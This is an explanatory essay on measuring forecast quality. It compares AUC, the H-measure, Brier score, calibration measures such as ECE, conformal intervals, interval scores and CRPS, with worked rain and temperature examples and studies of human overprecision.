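Suppose a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, which makes c the decision threshold. For each value of c, the user picks whichever cut-off on the forecaster's scale gives the lowest average cost per case. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, give the result in a simple form for calibrated probabilities:

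AUC = 1 − (average lowest cost) ÷ 2b(1 − b).

This average weights each value of c by how often the forecaster states that probability. Calibrated says 0.2 half the time and 0.8 half the time, so only users with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 count. A user with a threshold of 0.2 can do no better than always take precautions, which means 50 false alarms at 0.2 each, or 0.10 per day. A user with a threshold of 0.8 can do no better than never take them, which means 50 misses at 0.2 each, also 0.10 per day. AUC is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.5 = 0.80, as before. For the fifth forecaster, the thresholds are 0.27 and 0.73, so the lowest cost is 0.135 and AUC is 0.73.

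So the two AUCs describe losses for different users. But how bad it is to get soaked, compared with carrying an umbrella needlessly, doesn't depend on who made the forecast. Hand likens comparing the AUCs to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights.

His alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every model. His original default makes the weight of each c proportional to c(1 − c), so moderate thresholds count most. H is the fraction by which the forecasts reduce the average minimum loss, compared with forecasts that can't separate the two outcomes. With these weights, H is 0.41 for Calibrated, 0.24 for the fifth forecaster and 0 for Constant. It is also 0.41 for Overconfident and Shrunken, because the user can pick the best cut-off on any scale, so the H-measure, like AUC, doesn't measure calibration.

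Hand gives a real example in which the choice between AUC and H changes which model looks better. Two models predicted whether bank customers would turn out good or bad, one from facts such as age and number of children and the other from their mortgage and other outgoings. The second had the higher AUC, 0.591 to 0.567, but the first had the higher H, 0.038 to 0.035. Both models were close to useless and the data set was small, so the example doesn't show how often the two measures disagree on problems that matter.

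Hand admits that the default weights are arbitrary, and they also proved unsuitable for rare events. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) give the example of card fraud, with perhaps a thousand legitimate transactions for every fraudulent one. A false alarm may require a phone call, while a missed fraud can cost thousands of dollars. They propose a new default that gives the most weight to thresholds near the base rate.

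### The replies to Hand

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's algebra but not his assumption that users always find the best cut-off. They point out that the pair interpretation is the same for every model and involves no costs. They also imagine a user who sets the cut-off at the score of a randomly chosen case, with every value of c equally likely. The average cost then falls in a straight line as AUC rises, and the weights on c no longer depend on the model. But this would be a strange user, because the cut-off has nothing to do with the costs. With equal numbers of events and non-events, such a user would still lose half as much with a perfect ranking as with a random one.

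In a companion analysis, *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) consider a more plausible user, who ignores the stated probabilities and flags a larger share of cases the more a miss costs relative to a false alarm. If a miss accounts for 30% of the combined cost of one miss and one false alarm, this person flags the 30% of cases ranked highest. The average cost again falls linearly as AUC rises. For someone who acts on the stated probabilities instead, the matching measure is the Brier score.

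Their example compares two models on the same data. Model A ranks better, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.67 for model B, but B has the better Brier score. For users who take the probabilities at face value, the average cost is 0.33 with A and 0.23 with B. For users who flag a share of the cases, it is 0.19 with A and 0.25 with B. Which model is better therefore depends on how people will use it, and A gives the lowest cost despite its worse Brier score.

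These replies establish that AUC is a consistent measure for people who use only the ranking, but not that it is a good measure for people who can choose the best cut-off for their own costs, which is the situation Hand considered. By 2021 Hand and Anagnostopoulos were calling AUC "perfectly valid" as a measure of how well a model separates two classes. They still thought the pair interpretation was hardly relevant to most classification problems, since patients and loan applicants don't arrive in pairs with one known to come from each class. The H-measure isn't an obvious replacement for every purpose either. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) quotes a recommendation to use it in future evaluations and replies that the choice should depend on the aims of the study.

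### What AUC gives forecasters a reason to report

Byrne found that a forecaster cannot raise the expected AUC by being dishonest if the outcomes are independent, or if the forecaster knows in advance how many events there will be. (The second condition held in a prediction contest with 8,960 yes/no questions, where the organisers announced that exactly half were positive.) But any other numbers in the same order as the honest probabilities give the same AUC, so under these conditions AUC is proper but not strictly proper.

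When outcomes are linked, AUC may not even be proper. In Byrne's example, which he calls "rather contrived", there are four possible events. The first two happen together with probability 1/2. Otherwise exactly one of the others happens, the third with probability 7/16 or the fourth with probability 1/16. An honest forecaster ranks the first two above the third and expects an AUC of 31/48. Moving the third to the top raises this to 33/48, because the third event's rank determines the whole AUC when it happens, while the first two events each determine only half. The Brier score avoids this problem because it scores each forecast separately.

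For medical users, the larger problem is that a model can have a high AUC even if its probabilities are wrong. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in a study of 894 women, and doctors often recommend advanced surgery at a threshold of 10%. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but no woman's estimate could exceed 1%, so none would be recommended the surgery. Van Calster and colleagues still consider AUC essential to report, but want it accompanied by a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness.

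## The case for judging by calibration

Most people who receive a forecast see only the number. If a clinic gives a couple a 70% chance of having a child through fertility treatment, they will assume that it works for about 70 in 100 couples like them. They can't see the clinic's record, so they wouldn't know if treatment had worked for only 40 in 100 of the couples given that forecast. They can take the number at face value only if the clinic's forecasts are calibrated. People who put calibration first think that a forecaster has failed at the basic task if events given a 70% chance don't happen about 70% of the time, however well the forecasts rank the cases.

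### Risks that patients act on

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, make the case for judging by calibration in medicine, where reviews have found that researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination. They note that calibration has been called the "Achilles heel" of predictive analytics.

One example compares two models of a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a study of 2 million patients in the United Kingdom, the NICE Framingham model had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2-2011 had 0.771, so NICE Framingham was very slightly better at ranking. But its risks were too high, a fault AUC cannot detect, while QRISK2's were well calibrated. As a result, at the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and QRISK2 would select 110.

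The Brier score does get worse when calibration is poor, but a good score doesn't show that calibration is good. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Linard Hoessly compares two settings with two patients each. In setting A the true chances of the event are 0.3 and 0.7, and the model reports exactly those. In setting B they are 0.2 and 0.8, and the model reports about 0.445 and 1. A patient's expected score is the squared error of the report plus q(1 − q), where q is the true chance, so the averages are

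- setting A: (0.21 + 0.21)/2 = 0.21
- setting B: (0.245² + 0.16 + 0.2² + 0.16)/2 = (0.22 + 0.20)/2 = 0.21.

(The article prints 0.2 for setting B, but its figures give 0.21.) The expected Brier scores are equal, although the model in setting B overstates the risk by 0.22 on average. Patients in setting B are easier to predict because their true chances are further from one half, which offsets the bias. Hoessly therefore advises comparing Brier scores only within one population and checking calibration separately.

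The Brier score also doesn't depend on the direction of errors. If every probability is off by 0.1, the expected score rises by 0.01, whether all the errors are upwards or half go each way. A hospital planning its beds would get the wrong expected number of patients only in the first case, because in the second the errors would cancel out.

### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four increasingly strict levels of calibration, which they call mean, weak, moderate and strong.

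Mean calibration requires only that the average forecast equals the base rate. One measure of it is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of events that happened divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and a ratio above 1 means the forecasts were too low on average. It rained on 50 of the hundred days. Overconfident's probabilities add up to 50, which gives a ratio of 1, while Shrunken's add up to 0.5, which gives a ratio of 100.

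Weak calibration also requires the forecasts to have the right amount of spread. The usual measure is the calibration slope, which is the slope in a logistic regression of the outcomes on the forecasts' log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). It should be 1. Overconfident's 0.99 has log odds of 4.60, while the observed frequency of 0.8 has log odds of 1.39. The "unlikely" days give the same numbers with a minus sign, so the slope is 1.39/4.60 = 0.30. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme. This often happens when a model has too many variables for its data and fits the noise.

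A model can have both faults. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that was developed on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease. The disease was more common among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, at 44%, yet the model's predicted risks were still too high on average. They were also too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63.

Moderate calibration is what people ordinarily mean by calibration. The event happens in 10% of the cases given a probability of 10%, and likewise for every other probability. A forecaster can be weakly calibrated without being moderately calibrated. Suppose someone forecasts rain with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally often, and it rains on 30%, 30% and 90% of those days, respectively. The observed-to-expected ratio and the slope are both exactly 1, but it rains on only 30% of the days with a forecast of 0.5.

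A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, shows such errors by plotting the observed frequency in each group of cases against the average forecast. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal. Calibrated's two points are on the diagonal, and Constant's single point is at its centre. Overconfident's point for the "unlikely" days is above the diagonal, and its point for the "likely" days is below. Both of Shrunken's points are far above it, close to the left edge. When the forecasts include many different probabilities, analysts either sort the cases into five or ten groups or draw a smooth curve. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise curve. They advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a common significance test for calibration, because its p-value doesn't show the size or direction of the errors.

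Strong calibration requires the probabilities to be right for every combination of the facts the model uses. Suppose Calibrated also records the wind, and 24 of the 25 "likely" days with a west wind are wet, but only 16 of the 25 with an east wind are. A forecast of 0.8 on all 50 days matches the overall rate, but it is too low for the west-wind days and too high for the east-wind days. Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration "utopic". In their later review of performance measures, they mention the more practical check of drawing separate calibration plots for subgroups of patients.

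### Expected calibration error

In machine learning the most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = average of |p_k − o_k|.

Squaring the gaps instead gives the reliability term of Murphy's decomposition. For the four rain forecasters the measures are:

| Forecaster | Observed-to-expected ratio | Calibration slope | ECE |
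|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | undefined | 0 |
| Calibrated | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 1 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Shrunken | 100 | 1.99 | 0.495 |

Shrunken's ECE is the average of its two gaps, 0.792 and 0.198. Constant has no slope because its forecasts don't vary.

Like the reliability term, the ECE requires bins when a model gives every case a different forecast. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that bins distort the ECE in two opposite ways. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out. If all of Overconfident's forecasts go into one bin, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 0.5, and the ECE falls from 0.19 to 0.

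Narrow bins have the opposite problem of counting chance differences as errors. Even when a forecast of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, the observed frequency differs from it by 0.13 on average with five cases in the bin and by about 0.045 with 50. Calibrated's ECE of zero is therefore partly an artefact of the invented example, and it would probably be slightly above zero over another hundred days.

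Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose probabilities were distributed like those of an image-recognition network, and calculated its ECE on samples of 200 cases with the usual 15 equal-width bins. Over a million simulations, the ECE was consistently well above zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so an ECE from a small sample can make a good model look poor. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less bias than equal-width bins, and the best number of bins increased with sample size.

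Roelofs and colleagues used the ECE to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image-recognition networks, and the choice depended on how they estimated it. With the usual version, they chose the same method as with a more careful estimate for only three networks. This rose to seven with their own version, which uses as many bins as possible while the observed frequencies still rise from one bin to the next.

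Careful binning can't remove the difficulty entirely. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) adapt a proof that nobody can estimate calibration error reliably without assuming something about how it varies. If a model can output any probability near one half, then every method of estimating the squared version of ECE is wrong on average by about 0.125 in some situations, however large the sample. This is because the observed frequency could jump about from one probability to the next, and the data can't rule this out if no probability occurs twice.

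One way to estimate squared calibration error without bins is to sort the cases by forecast, calculate each case's error (outcome minus forecast), multiply the errors of neighbouring cases and average the products. For a calibrated model, each error is zero on average whatever the neighbouring error was, so the products also average zero apart from chance. If the forecasts are too high in some range, the errors there are negative on average, so their products are positive on average. On average, this estimate never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it comes close if miscalibration changes smoothly with the forecast.

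### Calibrated without knowing anything

Constant has an ECE of 0 even though its forecasts contain no information about any particular day. That value is correct, so a better estimate of calibration would not change it. By ECE alone, Constant ties with Calibrated and beats Overconfident.

Dawid made the same point in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) about a forecaster who always gives the long-term frequency of rain. He also described a stricter test. An examiner picks a set of days by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome, then compares the average forecast on those days with how often it rained. Constant fails if the examiner picks the days when the sky looked threatening, because the average forecast is 0.5 and it rains on 80% of them. A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's rain from the share of wet days so far will look calibrated over the whole record.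 But if wet days tend to follow wet days, an examiner who picks only the days after rain will find that the forecasts are too low.

A forecaster is coherent if their probabilities all obey the laws of probability. Dawid's main result is that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of passing every one of these tests in the long run. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's error has an expected value of zero given everything known the day before. The average error therefore shrinks towards zero, like the average winnings from a series of fair bets.

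Dawid found this conclusion disturbing. Suppose that for years the temperature has been above the forecaster's median on 80% of days. A coherent forecaster must attribute this to chance and continue as before. It would be sensible to adjust the forecasts, but doing so would make the forecaster incoherent. In a published comment, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but thought no person could meet its assumptions, because the forecaster would have to decide in advance how to respond to every possible future observation and discovery. He added that no finite record can contradict a belief about the infinitely long run.

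Dawid wondered whether some coherent forecasting method might be calibrated whatever the weather. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no such method exists. In his example, the chance of rain depends on the forecast. When the forecast is 0.5 or less, the chance is the forecast plus 0.5, and when it is higher, the chance is 1 minus the forecast. The chance of rain therefore never equals the forecast. For instance, it rains after 80% of forecasts of 0.3 and after 10% of forecasts of 0.9.

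Oakes's argument assumes that each day's weather can depend on that day's forecast. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) let the forecaster choose each forecast partly at random, so the weather can depend on the method and all past forecasts but not on the current day's random draw. They proved that the forecaster can then get as close to perfect calibration as desired on any sequence of weather, with no knowledge of meteorology. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected their paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

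Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game against a rainmaker who wants the forecaster to be miscalibrated.

1. Suppose the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, which may itself involve chance. The forecaster can work out the probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%, say. Rounding adds an error of at most 5 percentage points, and over enough days chance adds little more.
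2. So for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a reply that achieves good calibration.
3. The number of days and the list of allowed forecasts are finite, and both players may randomise. Under these conditions von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. It implies that if there is a good reply to each strategy, there is also a single strategy that is good against all of them.

The forecaster can use that single strategy without knowing anything about the rainmaker. Hart shows that N³ days are enough to keep the expected calibration error to at most 1/N, which means at most 0.1 over 1,000 days and 0.01 over a million. Good calibration over a long record therefore doesn't prove expertise. Later theorems extend the result to Dawid's stricter tests, provided the forecaster knows the examiner's rules. But the forecaster has to look at the sky to pass a test on days with a threatening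 sky, so passing these tests does require the information they are based on.

### Adding calibration to expertise

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) concludes that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. Foster and Hart still consider calibration useful, and ask whether a forecaster can become calibrated without losing the ability to sort the days. This is easy in hindsight, because replacing the forecasts in each group with the group's observed frequency removes the reliability term from the Brier score (which lowers Overconfident's score from 0.196 to 0.16). They call beating a forecaster's Brier score by at least the reliability term "calibeating".

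They prove that a simple rule can also do this in real time. Whenever the original forecaster gives a certain probability, the rule replaces it with the fraction of previous days with that same forecast on which it rained. After Overconfident has said 0.99 many times, the replacement will be about 0.8. If the first replacement for each original probability is 0.5, and rain keeps following the two kinds of forecast 80% and 20% of the time, the expected Brier score is about 0.176 over the first hundred days and approaches 0.16 after that. The guarantee holds in the long run for any weather and any original forecasts, even if the frequencies never settle down.

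These results use squared error, but a user may care about another proper score. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) examines which guarantees carry over to all bounded proper scores, a class that excludes the log score because its penalties have no upper limit. Calibration carries over, in that if the squared calibration error shrinks to zero, so does the calibration error under every score in the class.

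Foster and Hart make the face-value argument precise. Suppose someone always takes the action that would be best if the stated probabilities were right. They prove that the forecasts are calibrated if and only if this person would have no regret, whatever their costs and benefits, as long as these are bounded. Having no regret means that the person could not have done better in the long run by consistently reading "70%" as some other number. This is true even of people who rely on Constant, though they would do better with Calibrated's forecasts.

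Calibeating does not carry over. In Foster and Hart's example it rains on five of ten days, and both forecasters (the names are added here) are perfectly calibrated:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.2 on five days (one wet), 0.8 on five days (four wet) | 0.16 | 0.1754 |
| Bold | 0.5 on six days (three wet), 1 on two wet days, 0 on two dry days | 0.15 | 0.1757 |

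The spherical score is another bounded proper score. It divides the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²) and subtracts the result from 1. Bold calibeats Steady under the Brier score but is slightly worse under the spherical score.

The usual defence of putting calibration first is to treat it as an entry requirement and then choose the sharpest forecaster among those who pass. In the example, this rule rightly prefers Calibrated to Constant. For perfectly calibrated forecasters the Brier score is the average of p(1 − p), so it measures only sharpness. But Bold is sharper than Steady on four days and less sharp on the other six, and which of them is sharper overall depends on which score is used. A strict entry requirement would also admit Constant and exclude Overconfident. Real forecasters are never perfectly calibrated, so anyone applying the rule must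 decide how much miscalibration to tolerate in return for better sorting.

Foster and Hart resolve the disagreement between scores with a stronger condition, that a forecaster be calibrated within every combination of the two forecasters' groups. Bold fails this condition because it never rained on the three days when Steady said 0.2 and Bold said 0.5. In the long run, a forecaster who meets the condition does at least as well as Steady under every bounded proper score.

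## Interval forecasts: coverage, width and the interval score

The rule of choosing the sharpest forecaster among the calibrated ones is easiest to apply to interval forecasts. Coverage, the share of outcomes inside the stated intervals, replaces calibration, and the mean width of the intervals measures sharpness.

Suppose tomorrow's temperature equals a value read from weather charts plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. A forecaster called Informed centres each interval on the chart value. A normal quantity lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre 90% of the time, so Informed's 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 × 3 = 9.9 degrees wide. A second forecaster, Uninformed, ignores the charts and centres every interval on the long-run average. The chart value varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, so Uninformed's errors have a standard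 deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 degrees, and the 90% interval has to be 16.4 degrees wide. Both forecasters have 90% coverage, so we can tell that Informed knows more only by comparing the widths of their intervals.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues turned this into the general principle of maximising sharpness subject to calibration. They worried that the usual calibration check could not identify the best forecaster. Their simulation included two deliberately flawed forecasters besides the ideal and climatological ones. The "unfocused" forecaster blends the right forecast with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. The other forecaster, taken from the meteorologist Hamill, hands each forecast at random to one of three students. One student is always half a unit too high, another half a unit too low, and the third overstates the spread by 30%.

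The check uses the position of each outcome within its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, 5% of outcomes fall in the lowest 5% of the distribution, 10% in the lowest 10%, and so on. Over 10,000 simulated outcomes, all four forecasters seemed to pass. Every one of the students' forecasts is faulty, but the faults cancel so well that the share of outcomes below any point of the distribution is wrong by at most 0.32 percentage points. The students' 90% intervals are wider, however, averaging 3.6 units against 3.3 for the ideal forecaster.

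Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that the sharpest of all sufficiently calibrated forecasters is the ideal one, but they point out that calibration over the record as a whole is not sufficient. Correct coverage over the whole record is not sufficient either. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1 degree on calm days and 5 degrees on volatile days, that half the days are of each kind, and that forecasters know which is which. Intervals that cover 90% on each kind of day have a mean width of 9.9 degrees. A forecaster who widens the calm-day intervals to cover 97.5% and narrows the volatile-day ones to cover 82.5% still has 90% coverage overall, with a mean width of 9.0 degrees. Ranking by coverage and then by width would put this forecaster first, despite the overconfident intervals on volatile days, when the weather is hardest to predict.

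### A guarantee of coverage

Coverage is attractive partly because a forecaster can guarantee it without a good model. Conformal prediction methods do this by using past errors to adjust intervals until they reach a chosen coverage. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) describes the common "split" version, which sets aside some past cases for the adjustment.

Take a third forecaster, Clipped, who reads the charts as well as Informed but states "90%" intervals only 4 degrees wide. These cover about 50% of outcomes. With 99 past days to learn from, the method works like this:

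1. For each past day, calculate how far the temperature fell outside the interval. If it fell inside, use minus the distance to the nearer end.
2. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply the desired coverage by the number of days plus one, which gives 0.9 × 100 = 90, and take the 90th result. (Round up if this isn't a whole number.) For Clipped it will be about 2.9 degrees.
4. Move both ends of every future interval outwards by this amount, or inwards if it is negative.

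Clipped's intervals grow from 4 degrees to about 9.9, the same as Informed's.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. Suppose the new day is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that every ordering of the hundred days is equally likely. Then the new day's result is equally likely to have any of the hundred ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the temperature lies inside the adjusted interval. The argument does not require normal errors or a sensible forecaster.

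The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of past days as well as over future days. With any one set of 99 past days, long-run coverage will typically differ from 90% by about 3 percentage points. With fewer than nine past days, the place in step 3 doesn't exist, and only an unlimited interval can guarantee 90% coverage.

The guarantee also does not ensure that the intervals are informative. Uninformed's coverage is already right, so the method would leave its intervals about 16.4 degrees wide. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) note in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* that researchers on conformal methods often use "calibration" to mean this average coverage, which has no direct link to the other kinds of calibration.

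### What average coverage can hide

A forecaster whose intervals cover 95% of outcomes in nine weeks out of ten, and 45% in the tenth, has 90% coverage overall. If the storms arrive in the tenth week, the 90% average far overstates how reliable the intervals are during storms.

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from dozens of academic, commercial and independent teams. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) examined about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams, made one to four weeks ahead. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. A conformal adjustment based on earlier weeks would not have guaranteed 95% coverage, because weeks at the start of a wave are not exchangeable with the quiet weeks before it.

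Breakdowns like this need careful interpretation, because grouping forecasts by outcome can lower coverage in some groups even for a good forecaster. Uninformed's interval always ends 8.2 degrees above the average, so it covers none of the hotter days, yet the intervals correctly reflect what Uninformed knows. The pandemic result shows that people could not rely on the ranges when cases were rising fast. But growth phases are also defined partly by outcomes, so the result doesn't prove that the teams neglected information they had.

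Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, test forecasts of extremes in two steps. They first compare how often the outcome exceeds a high threshold with the average forecast probability that it would. Then they check whether the outcomes above the threshold are distributed as the forecasts implied. All three kinds of model they tested on UK wind speeds, from simple formulas to generative neural networks, failed. Adding a penalty for this failure during training improved forecasts of extreme winds but made the forecasts worse overall.

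Coverage can also look right when both ends of the interval are wrong. An interval from the 1% point to the 91% point of the true distribution contains 90% of outcomes, but 1% fall below it and 9% above. If the forecast is for daily demand, someone who stocks up to the top of the interval will run short on 9% of days, instead of the 5% expected from a central 90% interval. *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces a forecasting model for time series, therefore reports the share of outcomes below each stated level as well as the share inside each interval.

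Forecasters can game coverage by stating an unlimited interval on 90% of days and a single exact value on the rest. The unlimited intervals always contain the outcome and the exact values practically never do, so coverage is 90% even though the forecasts contain no information. Checking the mean width reveals this, because it is infinite. The mean width is less extreme for a quantity with natural limits. For a percentage, forecasting "0 to 100" on nine days out of ten and a single number on the tenth gives a mean width of 90.

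Width alone is no better as a measure. By width, Clipped (4 degrees) ranks above Informed (9.9 degrees), and a forecaster who states a single number every day ranks above both, because a single number has zero width.

### The interval score

The interval score combines the two quantities. For an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, it is

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside.

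The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each degree of width adds 1 to the score and each degree outside the interval adds 20. If the interval is 15 to 25 degrees and the temperature is 27, the score is 10 + 20 × 2 = 50.

The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper end of a 90% interval by a tenth of a degree. This adds 0.1 to the width every time, and it reduces the penalty by 20 × 0.1 = 2 whenever the outcome lies beyond the new end. The change therefore lowers the expected score as long as the chance of an outcome up there is more than one in twenty. The same holds at the lower end, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the interval they believe leaves a 5% chance on each side.

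The expected scores for the three temperature forecasters are:

| Forecaster | Width | Coverage | Expected penalty for misses | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 9.9 | 90% | 2.5 | 12.4 |
| Uninformed | 16.4 | 90% | 4.2 | 20.6 |
| Clipped | 4.0 | 50% | 18.1 | 22.1 |

Informed comes first, as it should. Uninformed loses mostly through width and Clipped almost entirely through misses.

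The interval score also penalizes faults that coverage does not detect. With Informed's knowledge, the lopsided interval from the 1% point to the 91% point has an expected score of 13.7 instead of 12.4. In the example with calm and volatile days, intervals with the correct coverage on both kinds of day score 12.4 on average, while intervals that are narrower because they cover too little on volatile days score 13.1. An unlimited interval has an infinite score.

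Interval scores for different levels aren't comparable, because the penalty rate depends on α. A forecaster with normal errors who reports honest intervals expects a score of about 4.1 standard deviations for 90% intervals and 4.7 for 95% intervals. The score is also in the units of the outcome, so questions about large quantities would dominate an average over mixed questions. The M4 forecasting competition used a rescaled version for this reason, and *ProbRes* (2026) does the same. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of language models, instead takes logarithms of the interval's ends and of the outcome. A range from 80 to 125 then has the same width as one from 80 million to 125 million, and an outcome at twice the upper end of a 90% interval adds a penalty of 20 × ln 2, or about 14.

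### From one interval to a whole distribution

A single interval leaves out most of what a forecaster may believe about a quantity. A full forecast distribution gives, for every threshold z, the probability F(z) that the outcome will be at most z. Each threshold turns the forecast into one for a yes/no event, such as "at most 20 degrees", which has a Brier score. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds these up over all thresholds:

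CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − x(z))² dz,

where x(z) is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. The result is in the units of the outcome. For someone who states a single value with certainty, it is simply the absolute error. For a forecaster with an honest normal distribution, its expected value is the standard deviation divided by √π, which gives 1.7 degrees for Informed and 2.8 for Uninformed.

The interval score and the CRPS can rank flawed forecasters differently. Clipped did slightly worse than Uninformed on the 90% interval score. But if Clipped's whole distribution is normal and as narrow as its 90% interval implies, its expected CRPS is 1.9 degrees, much better than Uninformed's. Both scores rank the honest, informed forecaster first, but the interval score depends heavily on how far outcomes fall outside the range, while the CRPS also rewards Clipped for knowing roughly where the middle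 is.

*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) gives a second formula for the CRPS, based on quantiles. The 95% quantile is the value that the outcome should stay below 95% of the time. Its score is 1.9 for each degree the outcome is above it and 0.1 for each degree the outcome is below it. For the quantile at level τ, these rates are 2τ and 2(1 − τ). Averaging this score over all levels from 0 to 1 gives the CRPS exactly, and averaging over only the reported levels gives an approximation.

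The weighted interval score is such an approximation for people who report a median and several intervals. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) set it out for epidemic forecasts in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. With K intervals, it is

[½ × |outcome − median| + sum of (α/2) × interval score] ÷ (K + ½).

Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 20 degrees, a 50% interval of 18 to 22 and a 90% interval of 15 to 25, and the temperature is 27. The median is off by 7 degrees. The 50% interval scores 4 + 4 × 5 = 24 and the 90% interval scores 50, as before. The weighted interval score is (3.5 + 0.25 × 24 + 0.05 × 50)/2.5 = 4.8. The interval widths contribute 0.6 and forecasting too low contributes 4.2. Splitting the total this way helps explain a bad score.

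The COVID-19 Forecast Hub judged its teams by this score. For deaths, each forecast consisted of a median and 11 intervals. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 27 models using forecasts made from April 2020 to October 2021. About two-thirds of the models were more accurate than a naive baseline. This comparison is hard to make from coverage alone, because a naive forecast can have excellent coverage if its intervals are wide enough. The Hub's own combination of the teams' forecasts was the most consistently accurate. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead.

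### The ranges that people and language models give

Most people who state 90% ranges behave more like Clipped than like Informed. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that in earlier studies such intervals typically contained the true value only 30% to 60% of the time. Moore and Healy call this excessive certainty "overprecision", to distinguish it from other forms of overconfidence, such as thinking oneself better than others.

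McKenzie and colleagues tested whether expertise helps by asking 92 students at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), and 43 information technology (IT) professionals for 90% intervals on 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. The researchers told the students to expect about four of their 40 intervals to miss the correct answer.

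On questions about percentages, experts' intervals covered 44% of the answers and novices' covered 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts' midpoints were closer to the truth, which raises coverage, but their intervals were also narrower, which lowers it, and the two effects nearly cancelled. On questions about quantities, such as student numbers or company revenues, the experts' coverage was somewhat higher, at 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to guess the results for percentages, and the students expected the experts' coverage to be about 75%.

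Coverage also depends on how the forecaster is asked for the range. For an 80% interval, a forecaster can state both ends together, or give each end separately as a value that the truth has a 10% chance of lying beyond. Both methods should produce the same interval. Mandelkern and a co-author, who think the case for human overconfidence is overstated, cite an experiment in which 80% intervals covered 39% of answers when people stated a range and 57% when they gave the ends separately. So part of the shortfall comes from how the question is asked, although 57% is still far below 80%.

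The same essay, *the case for overconfidence is overstated*, argues that people sensibly give up some coverage to be informative. For example, someone who expects to arrive for dinner at about half past five doesn't say "between 5 and 8". A commenter objected that this explains why people use narrow ranges in daily life, but not why they fail to widen them when a researcher asks for 90% intervals. The objection seems right. Experiments by Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, suggest another explanation. People's distributions reflected fairly well how much the quantities themselves vary, but people didn't widen them enough to account for their own ignorance, which they were aware of but didn't know how to allow for.

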